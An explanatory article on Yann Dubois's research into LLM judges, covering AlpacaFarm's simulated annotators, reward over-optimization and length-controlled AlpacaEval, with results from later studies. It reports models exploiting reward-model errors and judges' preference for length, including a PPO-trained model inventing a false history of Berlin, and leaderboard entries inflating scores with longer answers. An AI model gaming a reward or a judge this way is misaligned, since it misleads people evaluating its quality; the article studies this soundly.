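# Yann Dubois on language models as judges: AlpacaFarm, AlpacaEval and the gaming of scores by length

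## Yann Dubois, AlpacaFarm and the first use of a language model as judge

Yann Dubois is a machine-learning researcher from Switzerland who works at OpenAI. He took a bachelor's degree in biomedical engineering at EPFL in Lausanne and a master's at Cambridge, and began a PhD at Stanford in September 2020. Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Yann Dubois*, a profile from the Stanford fellowship that supported him, also lists a residency at Facebook AI Research and a job at Grab, a company in Singapore. In 2023 he was one of five students who built Alpaca, a small and very cheap imitation of OpenAI's models of the time. In The MAD Podcast's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview released on 21 May 2026, the host Matt Turck introduced him as co-lead of OpenAI's Post-training Frontiers team. Post-training is the stage that turns a model with a broad knowledge of text into a usable assistant. Dubois explains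 in the interview that his team decides which improvements from other groups go into a model, carries out the final training run, and works on general skills such as following instructions (transcript by thetranscriptdesk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*).

Between his work on Alpaca and his work at OpenAI, Dubois studied how to tell whether one model's answers are better than another's when there is no answer key. With others at Stanford he built two systems, AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval, that use a language model to decide. A language model that picks the better of two answers, or grades a single answer, is called an LLM judge, an auto-annotator or a simulated annotator. LLM judges are fast and cheap, but they tend to favour longer answers, so a developer can raise a model's score by making its answers longer, without making the model any better.

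AlpacaFarm was Dubois's first use of a language model as judge, but others had used the method earlier. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace it to a 2023 paper by Lianmin Zheng and others on MT-Bench, a set of test questions, and Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by people's votes on answers from two anonymous models at a time. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) cite earlier papers that used language models in place of human annotators. Dubois shares first authorship equally with Xuechen Li, Rohan Taori and Tianyi Zhang, listed in random order. Their co-authors were Ishaan Gulrajani, Jimmy Ba, Carlos Guestrin, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto.

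### Scoring answers that have no key

A program cannot check a reply to someone who wants nicer handwriting, or who asks for a famous speech as a rap song, the way it can check the answer to an arithmetic problem. Such requests have many good replies, which differ in accuracy, usefulness, tone and length.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (Davinci003 from here on). To evaluate the result, the team's five students compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and Davinci003 won 89. With 179 comparisons, chance alone can easily shift the win rate by four percentage points, and the students would have had to repeat the work for each new version of the model. Paid raters would have saved them that time,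 but for AlpacaFarm they cost $242 per model evaluated.

Comparing answers in pairs at least gives a number. The evaluator fixes a list of instructions and a baseline model, the one model whose answers every other model has to beat. For each instruction a judge, human or machine, chooses between the new model's answer and the baseline's. The win rate is the average probability, in percent, that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer:

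$$\text{win rate}(m)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(\text{judge prefers } m\text{'s answer to instruction } i)$$

A judge who picks one answer adds a 1 or a 0 to the sum, and a model exactly as good as the baseline, Davinci003, scores 50%. AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions come from five public test sets, which Dubois and colleagues combined to resemble what people had typed into Alpaca's public demo. The demo drew about 300,000 queries in its one week, according to slides in which Li presented their work, but they could not release the queries for privacy reasons. On 200 real demo queries, simulated win rates closely tracked those on the public set, with an $r^2$ of 0.97. The instructions are simple and single-turn, as Dubois and colleagues admit, but they seem a fair sample of what the demo's users wanted.

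Comparisons also drive training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards answers that people, or a model imitating them, prefer. They begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers. Next they sample pairs of answers from it and ask people which is better. On those choices they train a reward model, which predicts how much an answer will be liked. It gives each answer $y$ to an instruction $x$ a number $R(x,y)$, and training adjusts the numbers so that they explain the choices people made:

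$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_0)}+e^{R(x,y_1)}}$$

Finally they change the language model so that its answers earn a higher $R$. The usual tool in 2023 was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method, which maximizes

$$R(x,y)-\beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

averaged over instructions and answers. Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ the same probability for the fine-tuned model it started from, so the second term is a charge for drifting away from the start, and $\beta$ sets its price.

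### Thirteen simulated annotators

AlpacaFarm replaces human annotators with language models in both the training data and the final evaluation. Dubois and colleagues wrote 13 simulated annotators instead of a single GPT-4 prompt, which would have been simplest, because people disagree with one another and they wanted the simulation to reproduce that. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. They differ in the format of the prompt, the worked examples and the number of pairs they handle at a time. Dubois and colleagues also told one GPT-4 annotator to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. The two answers appear in random order because the models tended to pick whichever came first.

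AlpacaFarm uses the pool unchanged for evaluation. For training, it also flips 25% of the labels by replacing half of all labels with random ones, half of which are wrong. This halves the cost of labeling, because random labels don't require calls to a model.

AlpacaFarm tested how well the pool stands in for people by comparing its choices with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on each pair. The pool without added noise agreed with the majority 65% of the time, and a further, held-out person agreed 66% of the time. One of the single GPT-4 prompts did better than both, at 68%. A thousand comparisons cost $12 with the pool and $300 with people.

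The near-tie between 65% and 66% favors the judge, but random guessing would already score 50%. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For all 21 judges in their own tests, raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points above kappa. For the AlpacaFarm figures, if both sides pick each answer half the time, 65% becomes a kappa of 0.30 and 66% becomes 0.32. So the pool predicted the majority view of crowdworkers about as well as another crowdworker did, but neither predicted it well. This fits a 2025 finding by Elangovan and others, cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), that uncertain human labels can make a machine look human-level.

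The choice of crowdworkers also biased the comparison slightly. Dubois and his co-authors kept the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed best with their own choices, and later dropped one whose agreement with GPT-4 was only around 50%. That person may well have been clicking at random, but the exclusion still removed someone who disagreed with the judge from the human sample.

Newer judges do somewhat better, though on a different test that is not strictly comparable. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared ten models with 1,997 human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the best model matched the vote 74% of the time.

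### Whether the rankings carry over

Dubois and his colleagues built AlpacaFarm to test training methods cheaply. For that, the simulator only has to put the methods in the right order, so agreement on single pairs matters less. To check the order, the researchers ran the whole process twice, once with simulated annotators supplying the training data and judging the results, and once with people doing both.

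Besides PPO, the methods included best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward; expert iteration, which trains the model on answers selected this way; and binary FeedME, which trains directly on the preferred answer of each pair, without a reward model. "SFT 10k" is LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, the shared starting point, and "SFT 52k" is Alpaca.

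| System | Win rate, simulated (%) | Win rate, human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT 52k | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The two columns have a Spearman correlation, a correlation of ranks, of 0.98. This is the paper's headline result, but it is high partly because it includes GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and the raw LLaMA 7B, which are ready-made models that the authors did not train. For these four, only the judging differs between the two columns, and almost any judge would put GPT-4 at the top and raw LLaMA at the bottom. Without them the correlation is 0.94, because one neighbouring pair among the remaining six systems, the two SFT models, changes places. This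 is a good result from a small sample. If one more separate pair of neighbours had swapped, the correlation would have been 0.89.

The ranking of methods carries over from simulation to human judges much better than the win rates do. PPO wins 46.8% of comparisons in simulation and 55.1% with people, so it loses to the baseline in simulation but beats it with people. GPT-4 and ChatGPT both score eight or nine points higher with the simulated judges than with people. This may partly be because nine of the 13 simulated judges run on one of those two models, and Dubois and his colleagues found that a judge tends to favour answers from the model it runs on.

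### Over-optimization, and the noise that produced it

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. With enough training, a language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so its score keeps rising while its real quality falls. Dubois and colleagues wanted their simulator to reproduce this over-optimization, because otherwise it would lead researchers to train for far too long.

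Dubois and his colleagues collected preferences from crowdworkers, from the noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators, and from a single GPT-4 prompt set to give the same verdict every time. They trained a reward model on each set. They then optimized harder against each reward model, with more steps of PPO and more samples for best-of-$n$ and expert iteration, and recorded the average reward and the win rate at each stage. People judged the models trained on human preferences, the 13 simulated annotators (without the added noise) judged those trained on the noisy pool's preferences, and GPT-4 judged those trained on GPT-4's preferences.

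With both human feedback and the noisy pool, win rates rose with the reward up to a point and then fell. With the single GPT-4 judge, they kept rising, and best-of-1024 came out far ahead of PPO, the reverse of their ranking with human feedback. Someone who had relied on GPT-4 alone would have chosen the wrong method and seen no sign that they should stop optimizing.

AlpacaFarm attributes this to inconsistent labels, which produce a worse reward model with more errors to exploit. The paper measures inconsistency as the rate at which one annotation differs from the majority of three others, which was 0.35 for people and 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt. Tests of the simulator's separate parts showed that the random flips caused most of the effect. Without them, the pool of 13 showed no downturn in best-of-$n$ sampling.

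Dubois and his colleagues report that they tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the smallest of these that produced over-optimization. Because they tuned the simulator to show the effect, the downturn under the noisy pool is not independent evidence that the simulator behaves like people. The measured inconsistency would not have settled the choice either, since the pool scored 0.26 without flips and 0.43 with them, about equally far from the human score of 0.35. The experiment does support the narrower claim that noise of this kind is enough to cause over-optimization and that more of it makes the problem worse.

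Noise of this kind is also fairly mild, because it leaves the better answer ahead. If the pool prefers an answer with probability $p$, flipping a quarter of the labels turns that into $0.25+0.5p$, so a 90% preference becomes 70% and a 60% preference becomes 55%. Errors in real labels are less even. *CleanRM* (2026) describes the noise as differing from sample to sample, with clear instructions producing consistent feedback, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives the example of LLM judges that favour wordy but factually wrong answers. Such errors do not average out, and a reward model can learn them as if they were preferences. The amount of noise in AlpacaFarm is perhaps less of a worry, since *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites estimates of more than 25% for HH-RLHF, a popular set of human preference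 data.

The noisy simulator imitated human annotators more closely than the single GPT-4 judge did, but training on its feedback produced a worse model. Dubois and his colleagues asked people to judge models trained on each kind of feedback, again against Davinci003. PPO on human feedback reached a win rate of 55%, PPO on the single GPT-4 judge 50%, and PPO on the noisy simulator 43%, one point below the 44% of the model that all three started from. AlpacaFarm therefore recommends the single GPT-4 judge when the aim is to train a good model rather than to compare methods.

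The 43% can also be read less favorably. According to the simulated judges, PPO on simulated feedback had improved the starting model from 36.7% to 46.8%. Human judges saw no improvement from this method, even though the overall ranking of methods held up when they replaced the simulated judges.

### What length had to do with it

Given two answers, people chose the longer one 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. People chose answers containing lists 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%. Dubois and colleagues counted this similarity as a success, since the simulator was meant to reproduce people's stylistic preferences.

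Training then produced the longer answers that the judges liked. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Picking the best of 16 raised that to 570, and PPO on simulated feedback raised it to 637. (AlpacaFarm labels the last figure "tokens", but answers were capped at 300 tokens, and the appendix lists the same number under characters.) Sixty more steps of PPO brought the average to 863.

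Longer answers are often better because they have room for more information. But length is what statisticians call a spurious correlate of quality, meaning that it goes along with quality in the data but isn't itself quality. In an example from the appendix, the starting model was asked who made Berlin and replied with one vague sentence about the German people. After PPO on simulated feedback, the model gave a long, false history in which Celtic tribes founded the city and the Romans conquered it and named it "Berlinium".

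Neither the founding nor the conquest happened. The authors say they could not tell whether their training had improved faithfulness or knowledge.

Length alone is not enough to win a comparison, though. The longest answers in the study, at 950 characters on average, came from the raw LLaMA 7B, and people preferred them to the baseline's only 6.5% of the time. Length seems to help once an answer is coherent and on topic.

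Judges have changed since 2023. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011 for all 21 judges) between the difference in length and the verdict, though they used only one set of grading instructions. Yang and colleagues tested the same weakness by padding answers with a harmless stock phrase. Their measure of bias was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Both results can be right, because a judge may ignore length among ordinary answers and still favor padded ones.

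In 2023 the preference for longer answers was strong enough to muddle AlpacaFarm's most surprising result. When human raters compared each model with Davinci003, the 7B model after PPO on human feedback scored 55.1% and ChatGPT 52.9%. Nobody, including Dubois and his co-authors, believed that a model this small was better than ChatGPT. Part of the explanation is statistical, because each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points and chance could easily produce a gap of 2.2 points. The raters also never compared the two models directly.

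Length probably explains the rest. ChatGPT's answers were too long for the simulated annotators' prompts, so Dubois and his coauthors had told it to stay under 1,000 characters, and its answers averaged only 333. The PPO models trained on human feedback averaged between 624 and 683 characters at 40 to 80 training steps, about twice as long, and the raters preferred longer answers. Without the limit, ChatGPT scored 89% on AlpacaEval, against 44% for the PPO model. This gap isn't decisive, because the judge was an LLM, and AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators had liked long answers slightly more than people did. Neither of ChatGPT's scores compares answers of equal length. Dubois and others set out to estimate such a score for AlpacaEval in 2024.

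## Length-controlled AlpacaEval: the method and its results

AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm's evaluation. The same group at Stanford released it in May 2023 as a tool for developers, with a public leaderboard. It keeps the 805 instructions and the fixed baseline model, but it replaces the noisy pool of annotators with one consistent judge and lets models write up to 2,000 tokens instead of 300. In the first version, Davinci003 was the baseline and GPT-4 was the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0, released on 3 January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo for both.

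The judge gets the two answers in random order and names the better one in a single token. The software uses the probability of that token, so a verdict can be 0.7 as well as 0 or 1. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a run takes less than three minutes and costs less than $10.

### Why length went uncorrected at first

As in AlpacaFarm, both the judge and the crowdworkers preferred longer answers. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, the 2023 GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time and the crowdworkers 64%. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority in 62.2% of cases, only 3.5 percentage points less often than a single person did. The developers reworded the judge's prompt to weaken the preference, but they did not correct the scores, because the judge was meant to predict the crowdworkers' choices. However, they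 suggest in the documentation that the human preference for length may come from the way they collected annotations, and that their crowdworkers tended to put style above factual accuracy.

Once the leaderboard was public, developers elsewhere had a reason to exploit this preference. Dubois's lecture slides, *Scalable Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), count about 200 models on the leaderboard, report that the judge preferred the longer answer 74% of the time, and note that the top models had begun to over-optimize for length. The slides don't specify which comparisons the 74% covers, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 68%. The similarity between the judge and crowdworkers was no longer reassuring, because it was measured on answers that nobody had lengthened in order to win and reveals little about how people would react to answers lengthened for that purpose.

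### The regression

The length correction launched on 12 March 2024. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term for length, and then calculate the win rate without that term.

For an evaluated model $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the regression is

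$$P(m\text{ wins on }x)=\operatorname{logistic}\Bigl(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Bigl(\frac{\Delta_x}{\operatorname{sd}(\Delta)}\Bigr)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigr)$$

where $\Delta_x$ is the length of $m$'s answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $\operatorname{logistic}(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

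The model term is the same for every instruction and represents the general advantage of $m$ over the baseline. In the length term, dividing by the standard deviation puts the differences on a common scale. The tanh function then limits them to between −1 and 1, because the tenth extra paragraph should matter less than the first. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on $m$ vary with length. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being weaker at some tasks than at others. In this term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values set how much that difficulty matters for $m$.

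Dubois and colleagues first fit the difficulties, the 805 values of $\gamma_x$, in one regression over all the models on the leaderboard, with $\psi_m-\psi_b$ fixed at 1. They keep these values and then fit each model's three remaining parameters separately, using its own 805 verdicts. Both steps minimize cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to what the judge chose. Cross-validation with a penalty on large weights guards against overfitting. Because each model has its own fit, adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others.

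When two answers are equally long, $\Delta_x$ is zero and so is the length term. The length-controlled win rate is therefore the average of what remains:

$$\text{win rate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{x}\operatorname{logistic}\bigl(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\bigr)$$

This changes only the total. As *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out, the judge's individual verdicts stay as they were.

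In an invented example, a model has a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 1.0 and an instruction term of zero, and all its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since $\tanh(1)\approx 0.76$, the terms add up to 0.36 and the raw win rate is about 59%. Without the length term, only −0.4 remains and the corrected win rate is about 40%, so the model beat the baseline only because its answers were longer. Increasing the length difference to two standard deviations would raise the raw win rate by only about five points, to about 64%.

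A model still scores exactly 50% against itself, because the model and instruction differences cancel and the lengths are equal. Swapping the model and the baseline reverses the sign of every term, so the two win rates add up to 100%. Raw win rates have the same properties, and Dubois and colleagues chose the formula to preserve them. The formula also lets them predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, including pairs the judge never compared.

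### Changing the prompt

A score has high length gameability if a developer can shift it just by telling the model to write more or less. To measure this, Dubois and colleagues ran six models with three prompts: the standard one, one that added "Answer with as much detail as possible", and one that asked the model to be as concise as possible while still including everything necessary.

| Model | Concise: raw / length-controlled (%) | Standard: raw / length-controlled (%) | Verbose: raw / length-controlled (%) |
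|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 15.8 | 9.2 / 19.3 | 12.8 / 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 5.9 | 2.9 / 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. The correction did much less for Claude 2.1, whose range fell from 15 points to 12. On the corrected scores, the June 2023 GPT-4 led Claude by five points when both used their standard prompts, but asking only Claude for more detail closed that gap.

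The range in points grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, partly because the correction raises most scores. It does so because most models write shorter answers than the baseline, which averages 2,049 characters. Dubois and colleagues therefore divide the spread of each model's three scores by the average of those scores. By this measure, length gameability fell from 25% to 10%. It also fell for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not for Alpaca.

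Some of the remaining change in scores may be justified, because a terse answer can leave out something the user needed, and a good judge should mark it down for that. Zero length gameability is therefore not obviously the right target.

### Agreement with human votes

A score that ignores length can still be a bad guide to quality, so Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Length control raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 for the 38 models on both lists. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between a model's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to about 2.2.

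The bootstrap p-value for this improvement, calculated by resampling the set of models many times, is 0.07. If the correction made no difference, chance would produce a gain at least this large about one time in 14. That makes a real gain likely, but the p-value is above the usual 5% threshold, so the paper's closing remark that the correlation "increases significantly" is stronger than its test supports.

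Chatbot Arena isn't neutral either. Dubois and colleagues call it a silver standard and suspect that its voters look at surface features. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena, later added style terms to the regression that produces its ranking, and mentions AlpacaEval's tanh scaling as an alternative to the scaling it chose. The 0.98 measures agreement with votes from before that adjustment. If the voters liked long answers, a score that perfectly removed the effect of length might agree with them a little less.

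The correction reordered the top of the leaderboard. By raw win rate on 19 March 2024, three open models ranked second to fourth, behind the baseline. Their developers had tuned them, or filtered their answers, with a reward model called PairRM. After the correction, they ranked tenth to twelfth. The model that had been second, from the company Snorkel, averaged 2,616 characters per answer, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus averaged 1,388 characters and rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, which put it second. The June 2023 GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters, climbed 20 places.

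Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. The same pattern would also appear if tuning against a reward model had made the answers both longer and better, and the regression had attributed the whole improvement to length.

### When the longer answers are the better ones

Suppose a model writes longer answers about subjects it knows well. Those answers win because they are better, but the regression has no measure of knowledge, so it fits a large length coefficient. Removing the length term then also removes real quality. The corrected score will be too low if the model generally writes more than the baseline, and too high if it writes less.

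Dubois and colleagues built an extreme case of this to attack their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which is fair for a set of mostly useless answers. A plain version of the regression gave 25.9%. In this set the short answers lose and the full-length ones win, so the regression predicts that the model would do well if all its answers were full length.

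Their remedy is regularization, a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$. With the penalty, the fit explains as much as it can through the model term and only the rest through length. This brought the manipulated score down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. Dubois and colleagues report that the penalty has practically no effect on unmanipulated models. This is convenient for the leaderboard, but it also means the penalty can't do much about the milder, natural version of the problem.

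Length-controlled AlpacaEval tries to estimate what statisticians call a "controlled direct effect": the effect of which model wrote the answer, with length held fixed. According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, such an estimate requires that nothing unmeasured influence both the length and the verdict. A model's knowledge of a subject plausibly influences both. The instruction term helps a little, but its difficulty values describe the baseline, not the particular strengths of the model under evaluation. The guide adds that nobody can check this condition from the data, because it concerns unmeasured influences. Every relevant length must also have some chance of occurring, so for a model that almost always writes more than the baseline, the score at equal length is an extrapolation.

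One way to separate length from quality is to vary the length experimentally. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to change only one attribute, such as length. Since rewriting also fixes typos and changes the tone, they had it rewrite each result to reverse the change, then compared the two rewrites so that these side effects would cancel. For several leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They conclude that the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They didn't test AlpacaEval's judge, and Dubois's regression is less crude than a simple comparison because it controls for the model and the instruction, but their result still makes it more likely that some of what $\phi_{m,b}$ measures is quality.

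Human verdicts have the same problem. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used pairs of outputs in which the better one was nearly always also the longer one. People preferred the better output 70.3% of the time. When the outputs were regenerated with the lengths reversed, that fell to 43.7%. The midpoint of the two figures is 57%, so about two thirds of the original lead over 50% was associated with length. The paper does not call all of this bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and writing to a word count may itself change the quality.

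### Two simpler corrections

Other people had already proposed ways to correct AlpacaEval for length. Viet Hoang Tran Duong suggested a length-balanced win rate, which averages the verdicts separately for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and where it is shorter, then weights the two averages equally. The Twitter user Teortaxes and Balázs Galambosi, an independent researcher who became the second author of the 2024 paper, proposed a length-normalized win rate, which divides the raw score by a function of the lengths. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and kept the best, a logistic function of the average length difference.

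| Score | Points gained by truncation | Length gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Truncating answers makes the length-balanced score unreliable. Nearly all the truncated answers fall into the shorter group, so the few good answers that are longer than the baseline's determine half the score.

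The length-normalized score is a more serious alternative. It only requires dividing a score by a function of length, and it is less affected by truncation than the regression. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it estimates a defined quantity and its result still behaves like a win rate, which the length-normalized score generally does not. The regression also did better on the other two measures. Its lead of 0.98 over 0.96 is weak evidence, though, because the larger increase from 0.94 to 0.98 had a p-value of 0.07.

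### Other judges

GPT-4 Turbo produced all of these verdicts and was also the baseline. To see how much the results depended on the judge, Dubois and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models. All three judges ranked GPT-4 Turbo first, followed by Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large, the June 2023 GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so neither Claude nor Mistral ranked itself first.

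The scores varied more across judges than the ranking did. Mistral Large received 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo, 28.2% from Claude and 45.5% from itself. Five models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo are also easy to rank. Dubois and colleagues call these explorations preliminary. *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a re-check of AlpacaEval comparisons that included newer models, reports that the ranking under length control can depend on both the judge and the method of control.

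Dubois and colleagues tested their correction only on AlpacaEval, which has fairly simple English instructions and uses a single prompt for the judge. They also acknowledge that the method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. Someone who values brevity may not want that, since the corrected score gives a model no credit for saying the same thing in half the space. The method does not correct the judge's other biases, although the regression could include further terms, such as one for lists. In his slides of September 2024, Dubois wrote that the correction "seems to have worked" but might need an update.

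## How the corrected score held up in other researchers' hands

From 2024 on, other researchers tested whether the length-controlled win rate measures the right thing, and model developers trained against it.

### Length as information

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) treat the quality of an answer as the sum of its "desirability" and its "information mass". Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much the text adds to the instruction.

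Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to answer in different ways and had GPT-4 Turbo judge those answers against its usual ones. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers made illogical, biased or toxic also lost, although their information mass stayed about the same. Asking for more detail raised both the information mass and the win rate, and asking for concise answers lowered both. So this judge did not simply reward length. The division into two parts is less certain, because information mass rose steadily with word count, and in ordinary answers one rarely changes without the other.

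Their alternative to the regression, AdapAlpaca, changes the baseline's answers instead of the score. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the baseline answer from the same band. To check this against human preferences, they had 25 people who work with language models vote on both kinds of comparison. The "enhanced" prompt in the table asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

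| GPT-4 Turbo's prompt | Judge, raw (%) | Judge, length-controlled (%) | People, usual baseline (%) | People, matched lengths (%) | Judge, matched lengths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 70.2 | 49.4 | 66.7 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled score is unreliable because it differs by 7 to 24 points from human votes in comparisons with the usual baseline. That test is unfair because the voters compared answers of different lengths, whereas the score estimates the result if the lengths were equal. The score differs from human votes at matched lengths by only 2 to 10 points.

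The score did much worse on concise answers from other models. It gave Llama 3 70B 25.7% and Qwen1.5 72B 31.0%, while people comparing answers of matched length gave them 7.2% and 8.6%. Part of the gap may come from the wide length bands used for matching, since a 40-word answer can be compared with one of 190 words. But the regression also has to extrapolate furthest for concise answers, because they are rarely as long as the baseline's.

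The human votes also help show whether the correction removes something readers value. With the enhanced prompt, GPT-4 Turbo led its usual answers by 16.7 points over an even split. Matching the lengths reduced that lead to 8.9 points, so about half of the advantage depended on length. The length-controlled score removed the whole advantage, including the half that people still saw at matched lengths.

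Whether the other half is a bias depends on what the extra words contain. When an instruction asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 Turbo chose a long-winded answer over the shorter one that people preferred. On average, though, the people in this study liked detail, and a score at equal length doesn't reward a model for providing more of it.

AdapAlpaca also shows that when TÜLU 2, an open model, was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), most of its improvement did not depend on longer answers. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. It lengthened the 70B version's answers from 184 to 267 words on average. That version's raw win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual baseline and by 7.0 points at matched lengths. For the 7B version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points.

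### The score as a training target

The length-controlled win rate soon became a number that developers tried to raise. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, started from OpenChat 3.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained it with DPO for three rounds. After the first round, the current model wrote pairs of answers and a reward model picked the better one. To keep the answers from growing, they added a length term to DPO's loss:

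$$-\log\operatorname{logistic}\Bigl(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\bigl(|y_w|-|y_l|\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_0$ the model at the start of the round. The first term grows as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer is longer, the second term already lowers the loss, so training does less to make that answer more likely, and it does more if the preferred answer is shorter.

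Liu and colleagues also tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, and on MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10. Both benchmarks also use GPT-4 models as judges.

| Model | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no length term | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
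| Three rounds with length term | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The small model scored 50.5%, narrowly beating the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, with answers of about the same length. Liu and colleagues describe this as improving a 7B model "to GPT-4 level", but on Arena-Hard the model won only about 21% of comparisons against an older GPT-4, from March 2023. The second and third rounds added 21 points to the length-controlled score but nothing on Arena-Hard. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, fell from 72.0% to 65.8%.

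The version without the length term is a harder test of the correction. Its answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times as long as the baseline's, and Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition in them. Length control lowered its raw win rate by 12 points to 45.5%, still well above Llama 3 70B's 34.4%, so a developer who looked only at the corrected score would have thought the model was strong.

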